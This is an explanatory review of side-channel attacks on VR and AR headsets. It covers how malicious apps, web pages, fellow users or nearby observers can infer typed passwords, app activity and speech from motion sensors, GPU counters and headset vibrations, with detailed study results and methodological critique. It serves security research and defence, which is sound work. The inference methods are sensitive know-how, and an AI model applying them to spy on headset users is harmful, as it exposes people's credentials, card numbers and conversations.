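# Side-channel leakage in VR headsets: passwords, user activity and machine-learning models

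## How side channels arise in a VR headset

Side-channel leakage in a virtual reality (VR) headset is the escape of private information through by-products of the headset's normal operation, such as the wearer's head movements or the load on the graphics processor. VR headsets replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. Augmented reality (AR) headsets add digital objects to a view of the real surroundings, and mixed reality headsets let the wearer handle those objects as if they were in the room. People type passwords, hold meetings and shop in all three. Since the early 2020s, security researchers have shown that an attacker with no direct access to these activities can often use the by-products to work out much of what the wearer is doing.

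### What a side channel is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary describes a *side channel* as a way to infer a secret from a program's non-functional characteristics, such as its running time or memory use, or from incidental effects of the hardware, such as changes in power consumption. An older entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, refers specifically to leakage from a physical cryptographic system. The broader definition suits headsets, where the secret is more often a typed word or the name of an open app than an encryption key.

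*Systematic Classification of Side-Channel Attacks* (Spreitzer, Moonsamy and colleagues, 2016) divides a side-channel attack into a target, a side channel and an attacker. The target is whatever the attacker wants to learn about. The side channel is a physical or logical property of the system that changes as the target operates. The attacker observes these changes and infers their cause. For example, tapping a phone's touchscreen tilts and jolts the device, the accelerometer measures the movement, and an app reads the accelerometer through the official interface.

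To break encryption, an attacker finds a weakness in the cipher or tries keys until one works, then reads the protected message. An attacker using a side channel doesn't need to break the cipher. If a headset encrypts a password before sending it to a bank, for example, even a flawless cipher doesn't hide the hand movements used to enter the password.

A side-channel attack uses information that a system leaks unintentionally or publishes for harmless reasons, so it doesn't need a software bug. In a buffer overflow, by contrast, a programming error gives the attacker direct access to memory, and the developer can fix the error. Because a side channel has no such error to fix, closing it tends to mean removing or blurring data that legitimate apps also use. Spreitzer and colleagues also don't count anything an attacker can read directly off the main channel as a side channel. By that test,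 inferring speech from the headset's vibrations uses a side channel, but recording it through a microphone doesn't.

The earliest attacks of this kind, on smart cards in the 1990s, required physical possession of the card and laboratory instruments. Around 2010, phones made such attacks possible without either, because an ordinary app could read the phone's sensors. Headsets adopted app stores and sensors from phones, but place the sensors on the user's head.

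### The parts of a headset and the software above them

*SoK* (Garrido, Nair and Song, 2023), a review of 74 publications on VR privacy, describes the usual equipment as a head-mounted display with speakers and a microphone, plus two handheld controllers. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) combines an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes, with a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Most standalone headsets also have outward-facing cameras that track the room. Together these sensors give the pose of the head and each controller, as three numbers for position and three for orientation. Some models also track the eyes, the face or the bare hands.

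A virtual keyboard appears to float in space. The wearer points at a key with a controller or a hand, then pulls a trigger or pinches thumb and finger together. Some keyboards also let the wearer poke keys with a fingertip. Each key is in a different place and so requires a slightly different movement, which makes keystroke inference (working out the pressed keys from indirect signals) possible.

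A headset's central processor runs the apps, and its graphics processor (GPU) draws the scene. Programs running at the same time share both processors and the memory. When one program uses more of these resources, another may slow down, which is called contention.

Several layers of software sit between an app and this hardware. In *It's all in your head(set)*, Zhang, Slocum and colleagues examined Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an AR headset, and Meta's Quest 2, a VR headset, and found the same general structure in both. The manufacturer's own software turns raw sensor readings into usable data. A game engine, usually Unity or Unreal, runs above it and gives developers common functions across different headsets. Many apps reach the hardware through OpenXR, a standard interface from the industry consortium Khronos. Behind OpenXR, a program called the runtime may handle tracking, peripherals and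 the assembly of finished frames. WebXR is a similar interface for web pages.

In a shared virtual world, the app sends processed motion data to a server, which relays it to the other users' headsets. Garrido and colleagues note that filtering and compression degrade the data along the way, so the headset's maker has access to the highest-quality version and other users to the lowest-quality one.

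### Why apps can read motion and performance data

An immersive app has to know where the head is pointing. When the wearer looks left, the scene must shift right by the same amount, or the virtual world appears to slide about. In *Meet ARKit for spatial computing* (2023), a session for developers, Apple's engineers explain that an app doing its own rendering in a fully immersive scene must query the device's pose for each frame. The Immersive Web group, which develops WebXR, says in its privacy guidance that every immersive session exposes some sensitive data, because nothing can appear on the display without the user's pose. Apps depend less on this data when the operating system does more of the work. On Apple's Vision Pro, apps that share the view with other apps receive no data from ARKit, the system's tracking service.

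Performance data has a different purpose, which is to help developers find out what is slowing an app down. Headset makers and game engines supply it through performance counters, running measurements of how hard the hardware and software are working. Meta's store rule *VRC.Quest.Performance.1* requires immersive apps to draw at least 60 frames a second, with a few exceptions such as loading screens, and interactive apps to refresh the display at 72 Hz or more. At 72 frames a second, the headset has under 14 milliseconds to prepare each frame. According to Meta's *Rendering* guide, an app that misses its target may judder or show flickering black areas at the edge of the view. Zhang and colleagues cite sudden drops in frame rate as a major cause of VR sickness.

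Son, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Side-channel Inference of User Activities in AR/VR Using GPU Profiling*, count 72 to 78 GPU measurements in Meta's profiling tool, depending on the headset, and more than 150 in Apple's. They consider such tools impossible to remove without severely degrading the experience. That is convincing for a developer's test headset, but it is less obvious that every app on a customer's headset needs the same readings.

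Engines usually limit an app to counters about itself, but contention for the headset's shared resources removes much of that protection. When Zhang and colleagues had a person walk into view of a HoloLens 2, the frame rate of their background app fell from about 60 to 18 frames per second because the headset was busy mapping the person's shape. The app could detect the person from its own slowdown, without access to the raw camera images.

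Permission systems have mostly not restricted access to motion data or performance counters. Android, on which Meta's headsets run, separates "normal" permissions, which the system grants automatically at installation, from "dangerous" ones, which the user must approve. Motion sensors have often required neither. *Privacy Leakage via Unrestricted Motion-Position Sensors in the Age of Virtual Reality* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that apps and websites could read most motion, position and button sensors without any security permission through three widely used interfaces, OpenVR, the Oculus Platform and WebXR. *When VR Meets BCI* (Ni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still describes motion data as unrestricted in the mainstream interfaces, and cites a survey in which almost 42% of apps from Meta's Quest store collected it without requesting permission. Zhang and colleagues found no access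 control on performance counters in the two headsets they tested.

Newer systems are stricter, though unevenly so:

- On Google's Android XR, apps must request eye, face and hand tracking while running, according to Android Developers' *Understand permissions for XR*. Head tracking also counts as dangerous in the reference page *androidx.xr.runtime.manifest*, but apps that draw their own full scene through OpenXR are exempt.
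- Magic Leap, which makes AR headsets, treats eye tracking as dangerous and hand tracking as normal.
- Apple withholds eye input from apps and websites altogether and requires permission for hand data, as it explains in *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025).

Side channels in VR headsets commonly arise from head pose, because it is the one signal every immersive app needs and it changes slightly with almost everything the wearer does.

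### Where the attacker stands

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can install, observe and know in advance. Two equally accurate attacks can pose very different levels of danger if one needs an app from the official store and the other needs a tampered charging cable. Published work on headsets covers five main attacker positions.

Attackers most commonly use an app on the headset. They publish a game or utility that behaves normally while recording sensor readings or counters. Ni and colleagues note that the code can also come in a third-party plug-in, possibly without the app developer's knowledge. Whether an attack works often depends on whether the app can keep running while the victim uses another one. HoloLens 2 generally allows this, but Quest headsets allow it only for a few approved apps, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other.

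Wu and colleagues tested their attack with malicious apps and with malicious websites, which require no installation. The Immersive Web guidance calls this danger "input sniffing" and recommends that browsers withhold pose data from a page while the user types into a protected part of the interface that doesn't belong to that page, such as a password prompt.

Another user in a shared virtual space can mount an attack using the motion data that the server forwards so that each headset can draw everyone's avatar. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, a 2023 study of head and hand motion, deliberately uses only this data. The data is coarser, but the attack leaves no trace on the victim's device. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) adds that an attack open to a fellow user is typically also open to the server's operator,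 the app's developer and the headset's maker. An attack that succeeds with such limited access is therefore more worrying than an equally successful one from an installed app.

A nearby observer doesn't need to run any software on the headset. Researchers have filmed the wearer's hands, measured how typing disturbs Wi-Fi signals, recorded the clicks of controller buttons and picked up infrared light. But the attacker, or a hidden device, must be within range at the right moment.

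An attacker with physical access can attach instruments to the headset or its power supply, for instance to measure the current the headset draws while charging. This is the traditional setting for side-channel attacks on smart cards, and it assumes the attacker has the most access.

Ni and colleagues list 21 earlier attacks, of which 13 depend on installed software and eight on external equipment. The 13 include three avatar-based attacks. Under the model of Garrido and colleagues, however, another user who receives the avatar's movements would need no software on the victim's headset, so the number of attacks that require installed software may be lower than 13.

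### How recordings become guesses

Raw readings mean little to a person, so most of these attacks use a classifier, a program that assigns each new recording to one of a fixed set of categories. The researchers first ask volunteers to perform known actions, such as pressing the 7 key, and label each recording with the action. Training then adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. To test it, they run it on recordings they had set aside and count how often it is right.

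Zhang and colleagues recruited ten volunteers, who typed each digit ten times. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. A split like this can put recordings of the same person, on the same headset, in both the training and test sets. If so, the test measures how well the classifier works on people and headsets already in its training data, which usually doesn't include a real victim.

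A side-channel attack can lose accuracy when used on new people, rooms or devices. People differ in arm length, posture and typing speed. Rooms matter when the headset maps its surroundings, and devices differ in their sensors and processors. Zhang and colleagues found that the measurements that best distinguished hand gestures on the Quest 2 were not the ones that worked best on the HoloLens 2. Accuracy can also drop outside controlled tests. Son and colleagues report over 98% accuracy at identifying virtual objects in controlled tests, but up to 88% when participants handled objects in a real app. Some attacks still work well under realistic limits. Wu and colleagues recognised over 89.7% of typing, even though they assumed the attacker had no labelled data from the victim and did not know the victim's VR settings.

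The fixed set of categories is also a weakness, because a classifier trained on 12 apps will normally label any other app the victim opens as one of those 12.

### What an accuracy figure means for a password

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the number of options. Random guessing scores 20% with five equally common gestures and 1% with 100 equally common apps.

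Many studies instead report an F1 score, which combines two rates for each category. Suppose volunteers press the 7 key 100 times, and the classifier outputs "7" 120 times, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of those outputs that were right, is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of real presses it identified, is 90/100, or 90%. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 82% in this example. Researchers then average the scores over all the categories.

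Neither figure is the chance of recovering a whole password. If a classifier gets each key right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all eight characters of a password right with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. The same sum for other cases:

| Accuracy per key | 4 characters | 8 characters | 12 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 7% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
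| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% |

Real errors are seldom independent. If a classifier correctly identifies every key typed by nine people in ten and none typed by the tenth, its accuracy per key is about 90%, but it also recovers 90% of the passwords. When errors cluster like this, the table underestimates the share of passwords an attacker can recover.

An attacker may also get more than one try. Top-k accuracy is how often the right answer is among the k best guesses. Suppose the right key is the classifier's first choice 90% of the time and its second choice another 6%. The best guess at an eight-character password succeeds 43% of the time, as before. If the attacker also tries the eight strings that each replace one character with its second choice, the success rate rises to about 66%. Wu and colleagues report recovering up to 84.9% of passwords within three attempts. At their accuracy per key,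 one guess at eight independent characters would succeed only about 42% of the time, so the extra attempts, shorter passwords or clustered errors must account for the difference.

Login limits determine how much of such a list the attacker can use. A much poorer classifier might only narrow each character to five equally likely keys, leaving 5^8, or 390,625, possible eight-character passwords. If the account locks after ten wrong attempts, the attacker has about a one in 39,000 chance of guessing the password. An attacker with a stolen encrypted file faces no lockout and can test all 390,625, a small number compared with the 6.6 quadrillion possible eight-character passwords on a standard keyboard.

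## Inferring typed text from a headset's motion sensors

A person typing on a virtual keyboard must aim at each key, and the headset's motion sensors measure these movements. Four studies published between 2019 and 2023 used these measurements to infer what people had typed. Their success ranged from about nine passwords in ten to barely better than guessing, depending on the headset, the way people typed and what the attacker already knew. Typed text can also leak through performance counters, avatars and outside cameras.

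The idea of inferring typed text from motion sensors comes from phones. In *On the Practicality of Motion Based Keystroke Inference Attack*, Cai and Chen had 21 people type 47,814 keystrokes on four mobile devices. They could infer keys from the devices' movement across different settings, though users' habits affected the accuracy. A phone moves because a finger taps it, whereas headset users often select keys by moving their heads.

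### Why each key needs a different movement

Microsoft's first HoloLens draws its keyboard 1 m in front of the user's eyes, according to *HoloLogger* (Luo, Hu and Yan, 2022). If one key is straight ahead at that distance and its neighbour is 5 cm to the right, the angle between them is arctan(0.05/1), or about 2.9 degrees. On a row of ten keys with the same spacing, Q and P are 45 cm apart, which is about 25 degrees for a person facing the middle of the row. Keys on a higher or lower row also require a tilt up or down, so each key has its own combination of horizontal and vertical angles.

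The typing method determines how much of that angle the sensors detect. On some headsets, a cursor follows the direction of the wearer's face, so the head has to turn the full 2.9 degrees to reach the next key. On a laser-style keyboard, the wearer turns the wrist to aim a virtual beam from a handheld controller. On a drum-style keyboard, the wearer hits the keys with the controller as if it were a drumstick, so the controller has to travel the full 5 cm between keys.

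The head also moves when people type with their hands, because they look at the keys. *GAZEleak* (2026), a study of passcodes that people enter with their eyes, explains that the eyes and head work together, so a shift of gaze can come with a small head movement that depends on the target. The movements it relies on are smaller than one degree. In *Going through the motions*, Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023) could barely see their participants' heads move during typing, yet the headset recorded different patterns for "lazy" and "quick". They reasoned that typing A and then P should turn the head more than typing A and then S.

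The angles change when the person moves. From 80 cm away, the same two keys are about 3.6 degrees apart. If a hand holding a controller drifts 5 cm sideways without turning, the beam lands on the next key. Direction alone identifies a key only if the beam always starts from the same place, and researchers have disagreed about whether an attacker can assume it does.

### How the recordings become text

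An attacker with motion data must first find when the person pressed a key. People tend to move quickly between keys and hold still to select one, so a pause is a useful sign. Some typing methods give clearer signs, such as a trigger pull on the controller or the dip of a drumstick, while others give almost none. HoloLens wearers, for example, select a key with an "air tap", pinching finger and thumb in front of the headset's camera while keeping their head still. Typing "ee" therefore looks much like typing "e" with a longer pause.

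*I Know What You Enter on Gear VR* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that software recovered, within three guesses, 95%, 93% and 92% of passwords of four, six and eight characters typed with the headset. The reported rates for detecting the presses are identical. Since a single missed press can make the inferred password wrong, nearly all of the failures seem to come from detection, and very few from confusing one key with another.

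Running text also has to be split into words. When participants in the study by Slocum and colleagues pressed a distant "submit" button after each word, the head swing was obvious on a graph. Pressing the space bar only made them look down slightly. The researchers' program, trained on many people's sentences, found 69 word boundaries, about a third of the total, and marked more than 130 false ones.

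The last stage matches movement to keys or words. In the geometric approach, the attacker works out where each press landed and lays the pattern over a map of the keyboard. This requires knowing the layout, but no recordings of the victim typing known text. The attacker can instead train a classifier on recordings of people typing known words. A classifier needs no map, but it can only output words from its training vocabulary. Three of the four studies used the geometric approach, and Slocum and colleagues used a classifier.

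### Pointing with the head or a controller

Ling and colleagues tested Samsung's Gear VR, a holder that turned a phone into a VR headset, with a Galaxy S8 phone and a handheld controller. Ten people each typed ten random passwords of letters and numbers while a separate app, running in the background on the phone, recorded orientation. The researchers had already measured the rotation between each key and the "go" key. Because people usually finish a password by pressing "go", the researchers could use the last press as a fixed point for working out the others.

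The table gives the share of passwords that Ling and colleagues recovered on the first guess, then the share they recovered within three guesses.

| Sensors the app read | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, for typing with the head | 92%, 95% | 89%, 93% | 85%, 92% |
| Controller, for typing by hand | 84%, 91% | 80%, 90% | 71%, 89% |
| Phone inside the headset, for typing with the head | 42%, 67% | 36%, 62% | 30%, 56% |

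The often-quoted success rate of about 90% for eight-character passwords is based on three guesses. Ling and colleagues chose three because they thought most password systems allow that many attempts before locking the account. With one guess, the controller result falls to 71%.

The phone's own sensors did much worse than the headset's, even though the phone was fixed to the headset. Gyroscope readings drift over time, and the headset's software corrected the drift but the phone's did not. This correction keeps the virtual scene steady, but it also gives an attacker better data.

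Luo, Hu and Yan studied typing with the head on the first HoloLens, a mixed reality headset. Its keyboard stays fixed in the room while the wearer walks about, so the same head direction may point to different keys from different places. Their software, HoloLogger, therefore used the head's position as well as its direction. It also read the positions of the keyboard's corners from the system, which made the geometry much easier.

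Luo and colleagues asked 25 people to type 30 passwords each, for 750 trials in all. They recovered the exact password on the first guess in 73% of trials, within three guesses in 89% and within five in 93%. The five-guess rate fell from 97% for four-letter passwords to 90% for eight-letter ones. In a further test with five people, moving 1.5 m to either side made no noticeable difference.

All the passwords came from a list of the 100 most common, so an attacker could find any of them within 100 tries without headset data. HoloLogger did not use the list to improve its guesses, so the results still measure how well it recovered letters. The passwords were also simple, with only lower-case letters, because typing numbers or symbols meant switching to another keyboard. HoloLogger handled at most one doubled letter per password and would do worse on a string such as "eeoo".

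### Typing by hand when the app sees only the head

In both of those studies, the attacker's app read the movement that controlled the cursor. Slocum and colleagues had 21 participants type on a Meta Quest 2 with a handheld controller, but their app received only head movement because the system cut off the app's access to the controller as soon as the keyboard opened.

The participants typed words of two or six letters, 60 different words in total. The researchers trained the classifier on 19 people and tested it on the other two, then repeated the test with different groups. The classifier identified the word on the first guess 40% of the time and within five guesses 82% of the time, compared with under 2% and about 8% for random guessing among 60 words. On six-letter words alone, the rates were 66% and 93%, probably because longer words provide more movement to analyse.

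The abstract also reports 92% within five guesses for an attack trained on one particular victim, but this figure covers only six-letter words. The classifier trained on other people did equally well on those words, so the gap between the 92% and the 82% for unknown victims does not show a benefit from having the victim's own data. An attacker therefore does not need to trick the victim into supplying labelled examples.

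These word results all depend on knowing where each word starts and ends. Slocum and colleagues also tried the complete attack, in which the software had to find the words in a continuous recording before identifying them. They gave it the average time people took per word and tested it on five-word sentences from new users. They scored it by edit distance, here the number of words someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the output. The average was 4.6, against about 4.9 for random guessing, so the software got almost every word wrong.

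The sentences were random strings of words, so the software could not use grammar to correct its errors, as it might with a real message. The word classifier's results clearly show that head movement carries information about hand-typed words. Even allowing for the random sentences, Slocum and colleagues did not show with the complete attack that an app could use that information to read a person's messages.

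Differences between users also matter. Some volunteers who could not get the headset comfortable did not visibly move their heads while typing, and Slocum and colleagues note that familiarity with VR also affects how people type.

*Eyes on Your Typing Snooping Finger Motions on Virtual Keyboards* (2025), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes SnoopFinger, software that also infers typed text from head movement alone. Unlike the classifier of Slocum and colleagues, it did not need a large collection of head recordings from the victim or anyone else. In tests with 24 participants who typed with their bare hands, the paper reports a first-guess accuracy of 55.2% for words and 68.8% for reconstructing sentences. These are much better results for continuous text, although the change from controllers to bare hands rules out a direct comparison.

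### Can an attacker rely on fixed angles?

Wu and colleagues challenged the geometric method used by Ling and colleagues, which assumes that the rotation from one key to another is always the same. They argued that people move the controller as they type, so the angle to a given key keeps changing. To check, they had one person repeatedly type six neighbouring keys and "Enter" with the laser pointer of an HTC Vive Pro. The angle between "Enter" and each of the six keys varied widely from press to press.

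The test involved only one person, but the geometry supports the objection for any headset that tracks the controller's position. The objection is less persuasive against the original result. On Gear VR, the wearer could steer the cursor only by turning the controller left and right or up and down, not by moving it sideways. The fixed rotation was therefore a reasonable assumption on that device, and the high success rates are believable, but the method doesn't carry over to later headsets. Ling and colleagues themselves warned that an app might move its keyboard to suit the position of the text box, which would change the angles even on Gear VR.

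Wu and colleagues instead combined the controller's position and direction to estimate where each key press landed in space. All the keys lie on one flat surface, so the presses reveal where that surface is. The attacker can then compare the arrangement of the presses with a keyboard used on a different headset in a different room, without needing to know where the victim's keyboard was.

They tested the method on two headsets, the HTC Vive Pro and the Oculus Quest, with seven people on each. One person in each group played the attacker and the other six were victims. The results below are for drum-style and laser-style keyboards. The password columns show averages over passwords of four, six and eight characters.

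| Headset and keyboard | Single keys | Words in sentences | Passwords, first guess | Passwords, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vive Pro, drum | 95.2% | 80.8% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Vive Pro, laser | 90.8% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 86.7% |
| Quest, drum | 91.7% | 89.3% | 70.0% | 85.6% |
| Quest, laser | 81.1% | 93.3% | 72.8% | 90.5% |

The keyboard with the worst result for single keys has the best results for words and passwords. If errors were independent, its 81.1% accuracy per key would give an attacker about a 19% chance of guessing an eight-character password on the first try. Wu and colleagues achieved 73.3%, probably because their password method compares the shape of the whole path across the keyboard. If every press appears slightly too far to the left, many single keys will be misidentified, but the shape of the path will hardly change.

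The password tests were partly artificial because nobody typed the passwords in full. Participants typed each key 20 times, and the researchers built passwords from one recorded press per character. It isn't clear whether this made the passwords easier or harder to infer. Pressing the same key repeatedly may keep the hand in a more consistent position than moving around the keyboard does. But presses from different moments in a session may include more body movement than someone makes in the few seconds it takes to enter a password. Participants did type the sentences in full, so the word results are closer to normal use.

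### Why words are easier than passwords

An attacker can correct errors in the inferred text because a person typing English chooses from a limited vocabulary. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a participant typed "the marsh will freeze when cold enough", and the attack inferred "the marsg qukk frezw when cikd eniygh" from the sensor data alone. An ordinary spelling and grammar checker fixed every word except "will", which it rendered as "quick". Across the study, such correction raised word recognition by 25.9% on drum keyboards and 22.4% on laser keyboards.

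The same correction would be useless for a random password. "Marsg" is obviously a mistake in a sentence, but in a random password it is as likely as "marsh". There are also about 2.8 trillion possible eight-character strings of lower-case letters and digits, whereas the classifier of Slocum and colleagues had to tell only 60 words apart.

Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing whether head movement reveals random text, by classifying pairs of letters. Given the time of each key press, their software identified the right pair on the first guess 33% of the time, and within five guesses 72% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would get all four pairs of an eight-character password right on the first guess only about 1% of the time. That estimate is optimistic because the 121 pairs in the test came mostly from common English words, while a random password can contain any pair.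 The researchers suggest that the guesses could still shorten a search by password-cracking software. This would help mainly where login attempts are not limited.

Random passwords are far more exposed when the attacker can read the movement used to aim at the keys. Ling et al. and Wu et al. each recovered most of the random passwords they tested. Random passwords were harder to infer than words in the head-only results, but that doesn't make them safe from an app that can read the controller.

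Making a password longer doesn't reliably protect it. In the trials by Wu and colleagues, first-guess success averaged 67% for four characters, 61% for six and 70% for eight. Length can help the attacker when the person doesn't finish by pressing "Enter". The path for "QWER" has nearly the same shape as the path for "WERT", and without a fixed final key the software can't distinguish them. A longer path covers more of the keyboard, so it fits in fewer places. Ling and colleagues found the same effect. Without the "go" key, the software was left with an average of about 17 possible passwords for four characters typed with the head, but only about ten for eight.

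Capital letters and symbols made little difference to the attack's success in a smaller test by Wu and colleagues, which had one victim for each headset and keyboard. The attack still recovered more than 69% of passwords within three guesses. This makes sense because a symbol is just another key with its own position on the keyboard.

### New users and unfamiliar keyboards

An attacker usually has no recordings of the victim typing known text. *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* argues that training on known users is ineffective against others because each person types differently. Wu and colleagues also got poor results when they trained five standard types of classifier on the attacker's own typing, with an average accuracy of only 6% to 13% on the victims' single keys. But they attribute this to the keyboards being in different positions, which is a problem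 of geometry more than of typing style.

The results from Slocum and colleagues also show that *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* (2023) overstates the point. Their classifier worked on new people, at least for a small vocabulary. It used measurements of how the head accelerated and turned, which stay similar wherever the keyboard is.

The geometric methods largely avoid the problem. Ling and colleagues took their reference angles from the keyboard, and Wu and colleagues used one person's typing to attack six others. Luo and colleagues didn't train on labelled keystrokes, but they adjusted their software's settings using other passwords from the same 25 people, so their results might be somewhat lower for a new group.

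Needing to know the keyboard is a bigger limitation. Ling and colleagues' attack required a known, fixed layout. HoloLogger required both the layout and the keyboard's position, which the headset supplied. Slocum and colleagues' attack required neither, but an attacker might have to collect new training data if the keyboard were redesigned.

Wu and colleagues tested how well their attack recovers sentences when the attacker prepares with the wrong keyboard. For each combination of headset and typing method, they used the keyboards from the other three setups. Average word recognition was 68.7% to 86.4%, down from 80.8% to 93.3% with matching keyboards. All the keyboards used the QWERTY layout, as did all 13 VR apps and systems the researchers surveyed. They concede that their attack would not work on a keyboard with a random layout. The test covered only sentences, where spelling correction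 can fix some errors, so it doesn't show how well the attack would recover passwords with the wrong keyboard.

### Reading the sensors while another app has the keyboard

An app that owns the text box can read the text directly, so a motion attack matters only if a malicious app can receive sensor data while the person types somewhere else. The four studies differ in how well they support this possibility.

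Ling and colleagues recorded from a background app, but on a phone, where Android gave any app access to the motion sensors. Luo and colleagues describe a malicious app that records while the victim logs in to another service. In their user survey, however, participants compared typing in an app that contained the malware with typing in an identical app without it. If the password trials also ran the malware inside the app where participants typed, they show that head movement reveals the password, but not that one HoloLens app could spy on another.

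Slocum and colleagues tested this and found a gap in the Quest's limits on background apps. When a user opened Facebook Messenger on top of a game, the game stayed visible behind it and had to keep redrawing the scene as the user's head turned, so the headset kept sending the game head-tracking data. The researchers confirmed that their own app, with ordinary permissions, could record this data while Messenger was in use.

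Wu and colleagues ran their trials on headsets connected to Windows 10 computers, with the malware running on the computer. This setting is more permissive than a standalone headset because a program disguised as a PC cleaner can run alongside other programs. The malware could read the controllers' positions and buttons, which Slocum and colleagues found blocked on the Quest 2. Wu and colleagues also tested an Android app installed on the Quest itself, with only one victim. The app recovered 87% of eight-character passwords within three guesses on a laser keyboard and 75% on a drum keyboard.

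Wu and colleagues' malicious web page needed the user's agreement to enter VR, but could then read the controllers without asking again. By contrast, the microphone always required permission, and so did the front camera on OpenVR, although the user could only allow it for every app or none. They suggest that motion sensors lacked such controls because people generally thought the sensors were safe.

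### How far the results apply to current headsets

Most of the equipment in these studies is now old. Gear VR was discontinued in 2019, the year Ling and colleagues published their attack. HoloLogger ran on the first HoloLens, although the HoloLens 2 still supports typing with the head. Wu and colleagues used the original Quest and version 32 of the Oculus software kit. Slocum and colleagues ran their test app, built with a 2020 release of the Unity game engine, on the Quest 2. They found that a partly hidden app keeps receiving head data, but this depends on how the headset handles overlapping apps, which a system update could change.

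Nobody seems to have repeated any of the four experiments on a newer headset. Recent research has more often looked for new signals. *VRSafe* (2026), for example, reviews attacks that use video of people's gaze or infrared light from their controllers. SnoopFinger comes closest to a follow-up, and it supports Slocum and colleagues' central claim that head movement alone can reveal hand-typed words.

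Apps' access to motion sensors has changed less than the hardware. *Your Headset Is Listening* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) still describes headset motion sensors as typically available without the user's permission. Blocking controller data while someone types in another app, as the Quest 2 already did, is easier than withholding head data. It would also deny attackers the signal that gave the best results for hand-typed passwords.

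## Speech, health and identity in motion-sensor data

The sensors that expose typed text also pick up unintended movements, because the accelerometer responds to any movement of the headset. The headset presses against the brow and the bridge of the nose and has loudspeakers in its frame, so it shakes very slightly when the wearer's face moves, when the speakers play and when the heart beats.

| What shakes the headset | How the vibration reaches the sensor | What researchers inferred from it |
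|---|---|---|
| The wearer's face | Muscles push against the headset, and the skull carries vibrations from the vocal folds | The wearer's own speech |
| The headset's speakers | Sound travels through the frame | The speech of someone the wearer is listening to |
| The pulse | The body recoils as the heart pumps blood | Blood pressure |

Voices are fairly easy to separate from head movement because a voice vibrates much faster, at about 85 cycles per second (Hz) or more. The pulse is harder to separate because the heart beats about once a second, and people often nod or sway at a similar rate.

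The sensor also misses most of the detail in speech. It can accurately record vibrations only up to half its sampling rate, so a headset that takes 1,000 readings a second is limited to 500 Hz, while speech extends to several thousand hertz. Because the recording is unclear, an attacker uses a classifier to choose the most likely word from a short list.

### The wearer's own voice

*Face-Mic* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) was the first work to infer speech from a headset's motion sensors. To find out where the vibrations came from, the researchers first had a volunteer wearing an Oculus Quest say "one" and "oh", then mouth the same words silently. Silent mouthing produced only the slow part of the signal, below 100 Hz, so that part must have come from the moving face. The researchers then put the headset on a mannequin head and played the words at it from a phone. The sensors responded only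 weakly, which suggests that most of the faster vibration had travelled through the volunteer's skull and not through the air.

In the main tests, 45 people wore one or more of four headsets, including two cheap cardboard phone holders. They said 11 digits (zero to nine, plus "oh") and 20 words, ten times each. The table shows how often the first guess was right on the two more expensive headsets.

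| What the attacker had from the victim | Quest, digits | Quest, words | Vive Pro, digits | Vive Pro, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings matched to known speech | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Sensor readings only | 54% | 48% | 44% | 39% |
| Nothing | 44% | 40% | 33% | 30% |

The 99% figure applies to an attacker who already has recordings of the same person saying the same words. To get them, the attacker might run a malicious app on the victim's headset while recording the victim's voice in a shared game or meeting. Without data from the victim, digit accuracy on the Quest falls to 44%. That is well above the 9% expected from random guessing, but if errors were independent, the attacker would get four digits in a row right only about 4% of the time.

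With three guesses per digit, the same attacker reached 72% accuracy, about 2.6 times the 27% expected from three random guesses among 11 digits. Shi and colleagues describe the result as eight times better than chance because they compare it with the odds for a single guess.

When the software had earlier data from the victim, it could also use the vibrations to identify the speaker's gender over 99% of the time and pick the right person from the 15 Quest users over 97% of the time. Results were generally worse on the Vive Pro, which has a thicker face pad. The researchers suggest that manufacturers could add softer material between the headset and the face to absorb more of the vibration.

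### Voices from the headset's speakers

Sound from a headset's speakers can expose people other than the wearer. If a customer reads out a card number in a virtual meeting with a banker, malware on the banker's headset could pick up the customer's voice, even if the customer's own device is secure.

Cayir, Aburas and colleagues, in *Speak Up, I’m Listening* (2025), tested this idea with an attack called ImmerSpy. They played recordings of spoken digits through a Meta Quest 2 while volunteers wore it and moved freely. The recordings came from 16 speakers in two public collections.

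An "informed" attacker, who had labelled recordings of the victim's voice, identified 85.6% of single digits. An "uninformed" attacker, who trained the classifier only on other speakers, identified 71.5%. Adding 80 computer-generated voices to the training data raised this to 82%. Training data for a specific victim is easier to get here than in Face-Mic, which needed readings from the victim's own face, because an attacker who finds a video of the victim online can play it through any similar headset.

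The headline results are 74% for four consecutive digits, such as the end of a US Social Security number, and 62% for 16 digits, the length of many card numbers. In their introduction, Cayir and colleagues report up to 80% and 76% for the same tasks. They note that a single error can make a number useless, but they don't state whether a sequence counted as correct only if every digit was right.

The attacker probably did not recover 62% of the 16-digit sequences in full, so the figure is probably not the chance of stealing a card number. At 85.6% accuracy per digit, an attacker whose errors were independent would get all 16 digits right only about 8% of the time. A 62% success rate would require about 97% accuracy per digit, or errors heavily concentrated in a minority of sequences. If the researchers scored sequences by the number of digits predicted correctly, as they define accuracy elsewhere,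 62% means that the attacker got about ten of the 16 digits right, without knowing which ten.

The informed attacker's accuracy for single digits fell sharply with volume, from 86% at full volume to 63% at half and 21% at a quarter. Random guessing would score 10%. The classifier could recognize only digits, not ordinary conversation. In the experiments, the same app played the recordings and read the sensor, so the results don't show that a background app on a Quest could pick up speech during a meeting in another app.

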